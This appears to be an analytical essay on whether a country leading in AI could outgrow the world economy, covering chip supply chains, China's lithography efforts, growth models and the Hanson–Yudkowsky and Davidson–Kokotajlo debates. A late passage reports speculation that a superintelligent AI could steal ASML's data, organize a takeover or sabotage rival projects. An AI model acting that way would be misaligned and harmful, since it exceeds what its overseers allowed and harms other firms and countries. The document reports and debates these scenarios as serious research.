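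These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to different views of weak links. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Both sides can accept the arithmetic of weak links, because they mainly disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. An automated economy would, by definition, have few such tasks left, but the table shows that the difference between 90 and 99 percent automation is large.

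Foreign help would be valuable for slow tasks that more people or equipment can speed up. A leader with 5 percent of the world's people who can do such a task would have 20 times as many if it could also draw on the rest. Once AI systems have made everything else almost instantaneous, the extra people could make its research nearly 20 times as fast. Its lead in AI would then matter less than its share of whatever remained scarce. But if the task is waiting for a plant to grow or a disease to develop, foreign help makes no difference unless someone abroad started earlier.

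### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Very large groups of AI agents have nevertheless made major discoveries. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. The search alone took about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

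The result shows that a very large team can succeed despite coordination problems and shared biases. It doesn't show how much each additional agent contributed, because there is no comparable run with 100 or 1,000 agents. A tenth of the agents might have found the proof almost as quickly.

Mathematics suits large teams unusually well. Mathematicians can often divide a proof into smaller statements, which different agents can try to prove at the same time. If the agents write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which OpenAI used, a computer can check each step. In most other fields, somebody would have to read the output of 10,000 agents or test it in a laboratory. The agents also had a precisely stated problem, so they did not need to find a good question. Tang and Yang's AI systems rarely found one.

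A search for a proof also needs to succeed only once. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a crucial step, 10,000 agents trying independent approaches have a 63 percent chance of finding it, but if they all try the same approach, the chance is still 1 in 10,000. The variety of approaches therefore matters even when mistakes do almost no harm. Mathematics is the only field in which Tang and Yang found no shortage of variety.

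The agents may have relied on ideas from outside OpenAI, but this is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, even 10,000 agents benefited from a hint from two people outside the company.

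AI research shares some of these advantages. A program can measure how fast code runs or how well a small model predicts text, and all four of Tan and colleagues' tasks had automatic scores of this kind. A leader could therefore gain a lot from more AI researchers in mathematics and software without foreign help. In medicine, however, AI researchers could propose far more treatments than the leader's hospitals could test.

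## Chips, factories and customers that cannot be copied

An AI leader can copy a trained AI researcher in minutes, but it needs chips to run the copy, and no country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Chips are rival goods, as are the machines that make them and the power stations that supply their electricity. Customers abroad pay for part of this equipment. A leader that lost access to the rest of the world would have to replace foreign machines, factories and customers as well as foreign discoveries.

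### How the world makes an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips. A factory called a fab then builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon. This takes hundreds of tightly controlled steps, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply*. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Other machines lay down thin films, etch material away, and clean and polish the surface. The wafer goes through this cycle repeatedly. The fab or a specialist firm then tests the wafer, cuts it into chips and packages them.

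A finished AI chip contains logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that only four companies make these parts for the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

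The main makers of chipmaking equipment have their headquarters in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips*. The most precise lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the newest model weighs 150 tonnes and costs $350 million.

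| Step | Leading suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Optics and lasers for those machines | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging of logic with memory | TSMC | Taiwan |

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) cites a 2021 count of at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region had more than 65 percent of the world market. A country that wanted to make its own chips would have to replace its foreign suppliers at nearly all of these points, because a fab can't make chips if even one required chemical or machine is missing.

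### What a national supply chain would cost

The financial cost of making all its own chips looks manageable for a large economy. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* estimates that if every region had made all the chips it used, the industry would have needed at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment, and chips would have cost 35 to 65 percent more. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that the global supply chain saves $45 billion to $125 billion a year.

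These figures date from 2021, before the boom in AI chips, so the cost would be higher today. But the trillion dollars was the total for all regions, and one country would pay only part of it. McKinsey Global Institute expects the industry to invest about $1 trillion through 2030 anyway.

A fab already costs more to build and run in some countries than in others. McKinsey Global Institute compared plants that make 400,000 wafers a year with 28-nanometre circuits, a fairly old technology. Construction, excluding equipment, costs at least twice as much in the United States and Europe as in Taiwan. A fab in Taiwan or mainland China usually starts production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, while an American or European one typically takes 24 months.

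Automation could remove most of America's cost disadvantage against Taiwan. Labour accounts for about half of the gap, and construction for another 30 to 40 percent. Robots that built and ran fabs equally well anywhere would reduce both.

Equipment and materials make up about 60 percent of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan, but they contribute little to cost differences between countries because a small group of global suppliers charges similar prices everywhere. An isolated country would lose those suppliers. Comparing wafer costs between countries therefore shows what it costs to move a fab when its owner can still buy machines from global suppliers, which is much easier than making the machines as well.

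### China without the best machines

China's experience is the closest thing to a test of partial isolation. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV lithography machine to China, and no EUV machine has entered the country since. Later controls covered other advanced chipmaking machines, AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. China still has a very large economy, abundant energy and a government determined to develop substitutes for the technology it cannot buy.

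Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then combined these estimates with figures on Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings held.

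Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site had about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much computing power. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

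Comparing single sites can be misleading, because a country could spread its chips over many smaller ones. Total production is a better measure, and the gap in production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each has on paper about a seventh of the computing power. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so Huawei's output understates China's total.

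Even this output depends on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, the computing power Huawei produced that year would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

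Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. This helps with some tasks, but distant chips have to share connections, and the system needs more power and more complicated software.

China has also done better with some machines than with others, and its toolmakers now sell many of those that etch wafers and deposit thin films. The memory maker YMTC, which bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before 2022, is moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

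Lithography is the main exception. China has just begun to make its own immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light focused through water. It plans to build about five this year and 20 in 2027. ASML builds about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). A fab can use immersion machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive.

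China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. When Reuters described it late that year, it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. In October 2026, a Chinese start-up presented an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made, and promised a commercial version within three to five years. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade other countries to lift their restrictions.

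### How long ASML's machines take to copy

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China would have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use. The chip industry took 23 years to get from the first organized work on commercial EUV to mass production in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. A second method treats China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which gives 2039 or 2037 respectively. For immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

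These are starting points for a forecast, and they rest on the history of one company. China knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the source of EUV light before it switched to tin, and China doesn't have to repeat that experiment. China has also hired former ASML employees and stolen trade secrets. People who worked on China's EUV prototype said building it would have been nearly impossible without the former employees.

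China also moves more slowly because its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf, its chipmakers have less experience than TSMC, and its fabs have been reluctant to test domestic machines when they could use better ones from ASML.

Recent news supports a faster forecast for the older technology. According to TrendForce, the bank UBS now expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years, which means between 2028 and 2031. But UBS still thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expects early EUV machines by 2030, though not yet ready for commercial production.

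Complete isolation would probably hurt a country more than China's difficulties suggest, because China still gets some foreign parts, skills and machines. An American leader would probably have less difficulty than China, because it would start with Nvidia, Micron and several of the world's main toolmakers. The United States would still have to replace ASML and TSMC, and nobody has yet replaced ASML.

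### The world's other capital

Chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy would need. Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at roughly $400 trillion. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and the same is true of any other country.

A leader therefore cannot simply buy its way to a majority. Spending $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would add a quarter of a percent of the existing stock each year. The leader would need factories and robots that could build more factories and robots. How long it would take them to match the existing stock depends on how many there are at the start and how often they double:

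| Self-reproducing capital at the start | Doubles every month | Doubles every year | Doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| $10 trillion | 5 months | 5.3 years | 11 years |
| $100 trillion | 2 months | 2 years | 4 years |

The table holds other countries' capital constant, which favours the leader. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AI systems can do all mental and physical work. It doubts that capital could double every month at first, but considers faster doubling more plausible if a long acceleration in AI software has come first.

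A large country probably belongs near the middle row at best, because much of its capital is homes, offices and roads, which cannot produce robots.

Even a one-year doubling is demanding. If a tenth of all equipment wears out each year, the equipment has to produce 110 percent of its own value in new equipment to double within a year. If it produced only half its value each year, as in the earlier example of a robot economy, it could grow by at most 40 percent a year, even if nobody consumed anything. At that rate, it would double in about two years.

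AI could shorten this time. Better designs would let robots produce more for the same cost, and factories could run all night without lighting or shifts. But some parts of the economy would double more slowly than others. If fabs take two years to build, doubling chip production every year requires three under construction for each one in operation, because production must quadruple by the time they open. If they take one year, only one is needed. A country that could build fabs quickly would therefore commit much less capital before getting any chips.

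The location of today's factories could also determine where future factories are built. An American company's AI systems might show workers at a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after such AI systems arrive, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

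The leader's companies might own many of those foreign factories. They could buy them with profits from selling AI services abroad, and the income from production there would go to the leader. But the factories would remain subject to the laws of foreign governments, which could seize them or stop their exports. A leader that wanted capital it could rely on if cut off from other countries would have to build it at home, even if building in Germany were faster and cheaper.

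### How foreign customers pay for the next model

Training a model is a fixed cost, so foreign sales help a developer recover that cost and pay for the next model, as long as the developer has enough chips to serve the extra customers.

If a hypothetical model earned $100 billion more than it cost to run, half of it abroad, its developer could spend up to $100 billion on training without making a loss. Without the foreign sales, it could spend only $50 billion. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, halving the training reduces what each chip produces by 50 percent if c is 1, and by 29 percent if c is 0.5.

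Foreign customers could make up a large share of the real market. Most traffic to ChatGPT comes from abroad, but the foreign share of revenue is probably lower, because many users pay nothing and Americans may be more likely to pay for subscriptions. Forethought warns that a ban on sales abroad would greatly reduce AI companies' revenue and might hand their foreign customers to Chinese competitors.

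At first, however, losing foreign customers would free some of the leader's chips, which could run more AI researchers or serve more people at home. The harm would come later, when companies had less money to buy new chips. A leader that expected a short race might accept this, but one that expected to keep investing for ten years would have more to lose.

Foreign customers also matter to the companies that supply the leader. ASML, a Dutch company, spent well over a decade developing EUV machines before any chipmaker used them commercially. TSMC of Taiwan, Intel of the United States and Samsung of South Korea shared the cost by investing in ASML. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 percent in the second, TrendForce reports, partly because of export controls and partly because China was buying more Chinese-made equipment.

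Some analysts think the United States is too small a market by itself. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that strong demand lets companies cut costs, fund research and build larger plants, and that no single Western market can match China's demand. It recommends that the United States and its allies pool their markets.

Huawei's experience shows the limits of that argument. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers already want more than it can make. Chinese demand already justifies more production, but Huawei lacks the memory and machines to expand, so more customers would only lengthen its waiting list.

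### When researchers are scarce and when rewards are

Trammell distinguishes between growth limited by the number of researchers and growth limited by the reward to innovators. Whether AI researchers can make up for missing customers depends on which limit applies.

Suppose a country has enough researchers for 100 projects a year. If its companies sold only at home, 300 projects would be profitable, and if they sold worldwide, 600 would be. The country completes 100 either way, because it has nobody to work on the rest. Foreign buyers make each project more valuable, so companies compete for researchers and wages rise, but they don't produce any more inventions.

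Now suppose that AI systems could carry out 10,000 projects a year at the same cost for each. A closed economy would complete 300 and an open one 600. Researchers would no longer be scarce, so the size of the market would determine the number of inventions.

AI could make foreign customers more important by making researchers plentiful. Similarly, a larger market sped up growth in only one of Rivera-Batiz and Romer's two models of trade, the one where research could expand with investment.

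But AI would also make each project cheaper, so each would need fewer customers to be profitable. If the home market came to justify 12,000 projects and the world market 20,000, the capacity to carry out only 10,000 would again be the limit, and foreign customers would add nothing. Which limit applies depends on how quickly the number of AI researchers grows compared with the number of profitable projects.

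The two limits are connected, because AI researchers need chips, and private investors will pay for chips only if they expect enough sales. Chips are now so scarce that a company could use more almost immediately. But a company that wants to expand tenfold has to persuade investors that customers will eventually pay for the expansion.

The strength of the reward also varies by field. A better method for running AI models saves its developer money immediately, even without selling it, whereas a new drug for a rare disease earns nothing until patients buy it. An isolated leader could therefore keep improving its own AI systems with little need for foreign customers, but it might develop fewer products with a small home market.

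### Replacing suppliers with AI and customers with taxes

All these dependencies might be temporary. AI systems could design substitutes for foreign machines, and the state could pay for research that foreign customers no longer fund.

AI could help most with the parts of chipmaking that resemble software. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and better simulations could replace some physical tests. Automated laboratories could run more experiments, and AI researchers could learn more from each one. The AI Futures Project considers these effects a large source of uncertainty in its forecasts but expects physical experiments with materials and processes to remain a bottleneck.

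The effect on the schedule depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from machines like China's prototype to mass production. If AI made half of a 14-year project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take 7.7 years. If it did the same for nine tenths of the work, the project would take 2.7 years.

AI researchers might also avoid ASML's design. The American company xLight wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, and a group connected with Tsinghua University in China is working on another accelerator method. The company Substrate is trying to use X-rays instead. None of these projects has produced a commercial machine. Besides the right light, a fab needs mirrors, masks and chemicals that work with it, and the whole system has to run for months with few defects.

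The case for state funding is strongest where only money is missing. In the invented example, losing its foreign customers left the developer with $50 billion less to spend on training. A government in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, could replace that sum with less than 0.2 percent of annual output. Governments already subsidize chip factories. Germany covered about half the cost of a new European fab, and McKinsey Global Institute calculates that similar support would cut the cost of a wafer made in Germany from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

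Money helps less when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. China announced $43 billion for domestic EUV development, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that such programmes often waste money on duplicate projects and keep unworkable ones alive for political reasons. A company that sells to demanding customers quickly learns when its machine is unreliable, whereas a state laboratory may find out much later or have reasons not to report it.

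A government can recreate some of this pressure by requiring its chipmakers to test domestic machines. The tests would be expensive, because poor machines spoil wafers that good machines could have turned into chips. But export controls have already made Chinese chipmakers more willing to try domestic equipment, since they no longer have a better choice for some machines.

Stockpiles can also delay shortages. China's reserve of foreign HBM has supported its AI chip production for about two years, and a leader that expected to lose its suppliers could store memory, chemicals and spare parts. It could also keep using its existing EUV machines for as long as its own technicians could repair them. It would still need to develop substitutes before its stocks ran out.

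Delays matter more when growth is fast. An economy growing 3 percent a year is 16 percent larger after five years, so a country that did not grow in that time could still catch up. If capital doubled every year, a rival with access to the missing machines could expand 32-fold in those five years. An isolated leader would therefore have to replace ASML and TSMC much faster than China has managed so far, even though its AI systems would still have to wait for a test fab to produce wafers.

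## Whether the world's scale is decisive: two arguments tested

A long enough head start might let a leader win even if it has to wait years for a foreign machine, while a much larger group of rivals might still beat a leader that has every machine it needs. In late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a smaller version of this problem, which was whether a single AI project, rather than a country, could outgrow the whole economy around it. They debated it again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

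### One AI project against everyone else

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds a big improvement to the design of its AI system, and the system then advances very quickly. In 2008 Hanson put the chance of such a sudden jump to overwhelming power below 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

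Hanson reasoned that intelligence is skill at many different mental tasks, each of which needs good software. To become much more intelligent, a system would need improvements to thousands of separate parts. Other people are already working on such parts and selling the results, so a small project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. If better software makes it easier to write software, everyone benefits. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would earn less from them. Hanson compared the scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

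Yudkowsky answered that an AI system could rewrite the software it thinks with, so each improvement would help it find the next. The system would also keep most of the benefit, because AI systems in 2008 had such different designs that an improvement to one was usually useless to another.

The point about different designs no longer fits the field well, because today's language models are built on the transformer and developers learn from one another. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew on training techniques from American companies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the smaller predictions the two men made during their debate and finds that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. But AI systems now do much of the work on new AI systems at the leading companies, which is an early form of the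 loop Yudkowsky described. Hanson was also objecting to a project that starts with almost nothing, so his objection is weaker against a country that has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Why leading nations do not run away

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked why the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge soon crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already learned.

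Yudkowsky contrasted this with human evolution, in which our ancestors moved further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements in one species did not spread to the other. Kremer's isolated continents fit the same explanation.

Yudkowsky then described two extreme ways in which AI could take off:

| | One project runs ahead | Many projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them |
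| Number of leading projects | Few | Many |
| Discoveries | Projects keep them secret | Projects sell them, because selling pays better |
| Main source of progress | The project's own work | The whole AI economy |
| Small leads | Grow until rivals no longer matter | Stay small, because followers learn cheaply |

These conditions don't have to occur together. Today's AI industry has similar designs, as in the right-hand column, but it has only a few leading projects, which keep many of their methods secret.

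By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that the shared version was possible, partly because chess programs had improved faster once programmers published their code. But he still expected one project to get far ahead of the others. In a deliberately extreme example, he imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No rival is likely to find the trick in the same five seconds, however freely projects usually share their work. More generally, a lead matters if the leader can use it before others learn what it knows.

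### A quarter of the world against the other three quarters

Forethought compares whole economies with an equation for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k · Y0 · t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output t years later, and k is a constant that sets how much size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Output would become infinite when k · Y0 · t reaches 1.

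Suppose the world's output is 1 and growth would run away in 30 years if every country traded freely, so k is 1/30. A country with a quarter of world output would take 120 years alone, while the rest of the world together would take 40.

| Years after the split | Leader alone | Rest of the world, pooled | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 17% |
| 30 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 10% |
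| 39 | 0.37 | 30.00 | 1% |

The leader would also be much poorer than if it had stayed. After 29 years, a quarter of a united world's output would be 7.5, while the leader on its own would produce 0.33.

Under this equation, a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. If it started with 60 percent and grew alone, its output would become infinite in 50 years, and the others' in 75. It would still produce far less than if it had not separated. After 29 years, its output would be 1.4 times the world's starting output, compared with 18 times if it had kept 60 percent of a united world's output.

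The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise that above half, and points out that Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the US share to about 70 percent, or China's to two thirds. The British example is weak support because it covers one country over four centuries, and Britain started from a very small share. A country that starts at a quarter would have to produce most of the world's output while most factories and workers were still abroad.

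The result changes if the rest of the world does not pool its resources. Suppose it splits into three blocs with 20 percent of world output each and one with 15 percent. Alone, the larger blocs would take 150 years and the smallest 200, so the leader would get there first. After 118 years, it would produce 83 percent of world output. A leader with a quarter of world output therefore doesn't need a majority if no rival bloc is larger. But the other countries would have a strong reason to unite, because doing so would cut their time from 150 years to 40.

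### What a head start has to achieve

A leader could also begin its rapid growth before the others. In the example where it has a quarter of world output, it would have to triple its output before they started to grow rapidly, just to match their combined output. That would take 80 years, because the chosen k gives it a growth rate of less than 1 percent at first. An automated economy could have a much higher k, which would shorten that time, but the leader would still have to triple its output.

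The next table shows how fast a leader's output would have to grow to match everyone else's within six months if theirs did not change.

| Leader's share at the start | Growth needed | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5-fold | 10 months |
| 25% | 3-fold | 3.8 months |
| 10% | 9-fold | 1.9 months |
| 5% | 19-fold | 1.4 months |

Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after full automation. If output grew at the same pace, six months would be enough only for a leader that already produced about 41 percent of the world's output.

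When two countries follow the same accelerating growth path a fixed number of years apart, the leader's advantage in output grows. Forethought gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of 3 percent a year, it is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

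Leaving the world economy could also reduce the leader's head start. Forethought imagines a sudden split that cuts every country's output to a third, so a leader that produced most of the world's output still would. The leader would recover its old output in 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. But the leader might lose a larger share of its output than the others. If it started with 60 percent of world output and fell to a third of its old level while the others fell only to half, each side would produce the same amount. The leader could lower this risk by withdrawing gradually and replacing foreign suppliers before it stopped buying from them.

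### What six months would be worth

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, considers copying the most serious obstacle to its conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed with him in a long written exchange in 2025.

Kokotajlo argued that people copy at human speed. If a leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers who took a year to understand and reproduce one of its products would finish with something a century out of date. Secrets would also leak less often, because AI systems in a data centre would replace the employees who now know them.

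Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI systems too. Copiers start with clues, such as a finished product, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

They then found they were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had assumed that for some months only the leader would have superintelligent AI. Davidson had assumed that Europe would use Chinese systems six months behind the best, and could buy access to American ones. Kokotajlo thought that systems six months behind would be little use during very rapid progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, the leader's AI research is at one stage roughly 100 times as fast as that of a project six months behind. Davidson roughly estimated that the gap might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that copying could be too slow in that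 case.

But Davidson expects that gap to close, because software cannot keep improving forever on the same chips. When the leader's software progress slows, the others can catch up in AI even if they are far behind in robots and factories. The leader therefore must acquire more than half of the world's useful physical capital before then. If it fails, the larger side will build more machines in its next doubling than the leader has ever built, and learn more from building them. Davidson allows that smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and that several small rounds of construction could teach more than one large round.

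Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get that far because factories would start multiplying while software was still improving. He considered it possible even for a small country such as Israel, if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he conceded that trailing countries could nearly catch up if industry took many more years to grow after software had stopped improving quickly.

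In Davidson's figures for a single company, the outcome depends heavily on the speed of construction. In one of the versions he considered more plausible, the company starts with $250 billion of physical capital, has a six-month lead and doubles its capital every month. It would end with $16 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the world. To match the world in six months, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson expected the doublings to get faster but still thought the company would probably not succeed.

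A country would start with far more capital than that, but it would be harder to coordinate. A company can refuse sales that help its rivals. To keep its lead, a country would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, even though those sales would raise the country's output.

A majority might not last either, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if other countries could claim resources in proportion to their output, the leader would only keep its existing share.

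### What a foreign supplier could charge

A leader does not have to make for itself what foreign suppliers will sell it. But a monopoly supplier can demand a share of the gains, and a leader that gives away enough of them may not outgrow anyone. Davidson's example was ASML, the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. ASML could refuse the leader's offer, wait six months for a rival to develop similar AI, and then deal with the rival.

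Suppose the leader would gain $1 trillion from new ASML machines now, or $200 billion if it had to build its own later. It would pay at most $800 billion for ASML's. If a rival would pay $600 billion in six months, ASML would accept no less than that today, so the price would be between $600 billion and $800 billion. If no rival could ever buy the machines, ASML would have to accept whatever the leader offered or sell nothing.

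Rapid growth would make waiting more expensive for ASML as well. If ASML could double the leader's money in six months by investing it, $300 billion now would be worth as much as $600 billion six months from now. The leader could therefore pay less if it let ASML invest in the leader's economy.

Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find ways around ASML. It could steal the company's data, hire away its employees, organize a takeover, or buy from its suppliers and build machines of its own in less than six months. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its most sensitive data on computers without an internet connection and in its employees' heads. Its factories also contain equipment that took suppliers many years to make, so he expected a copy to take many months even with far better AI.

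Davidson's estimate fits China's experience better. Former ASML employees and stolen trade secrets have not yet given China a machine that chipmakers can use, though China did not have superintelligent AI.

ASML's ability to wait for another buyer depends on governments. If the United States led in AI and China was the main rival, ASML could threaten to wait for a Chinese buyer only if the Dutch government began to allow EUV sales to China. If China led instead, ASML could wait for American buyers. The leader could also try to stop others from developing comparable AI, for example by sabotage. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's best point, because it would leave ASML with no other buyer to wait for.

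Most foreign suppliers face more competition than ASML does, but the leader's AI companies may too. If only one company sold advanced AI, it could charge German manufacturers nearly everything they gained by using it. If several competed, Forethought expects that the manufacturers might keep most of the gain. Kokotajlo doubted this, because superintelligent systems could coordinate instead of undercutting one another. He noted that Europe's trading companies and nations also competed after 1500, yet the people in America, Africa and Asia who supplied labour and materials did not capture most of the gains. But Europeans often used force as well as trade, so this history is weak evidence of what suppliers could get in a free bargain.

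### The premises on each side

The case for self-made scale rests on four premises:

- Progress depends on effective research effort, whoever or whatever supplies it, and not on the number of people.
- A country can create research effort by investing in chips and AI systems.
- The process has increasing returns, so a larger research effort leads to faster and faster growth.
- The leader can make the necessary inputs at home, or store enough of them to last until it can.

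The case for the world's scale also has four:

- Growth depends on inputs that countries pool through trade and shared discoveries.
- Most of the physical inputs are outside the leader's borders.
- Other countries can pool those inputs without the leader, and have comparable AI.
- The leader cannot replace what it loses before the others overtake it.

There is good evidence that research effort matters more than headcount. Yudkowsky's example is Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess match against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The crowd played better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won. Most of his opponents could contribute little, and a strong player among them could not copy that skill to the rest the way an AI system could. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, Kasparov could read the crowd's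 discussions.

The premise that investment can create research effort has even better support. AI agents at OpenAI already put in more workdays than the research staff, though they still need human help. Limits on parallel research could make additional agents much less useful, but no country could have added human researchers so quickly.

Increasing returns are much less certain. Estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above it, and those for technology as a whole are well below 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, with physical bottlenecks and regulation among the open questions. This uncertainty favours neither side, because the equation that lets a large leader pull ahead also lets a larger group of rivals do so. If growth were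 merely exponential and equally fast everywhere, neither side would outgrow the other.

It is almost certain that growth depends on inputs from many countries and that most of the world's factories are outside any likely leader. The chip supply chain alone establishes this dependence today. Both sides of the 2025 exchange accepted the dependence but disagreed about how long it would last.

The weakest part of the case for the world's scale is the premise that other countries would pool their inputs and have comparable AI. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's AI computing power, and some countries outside the United States are rivals that already restrict trade with one another. These countries could use the leader's AI systems, but the leader could withdraw them.

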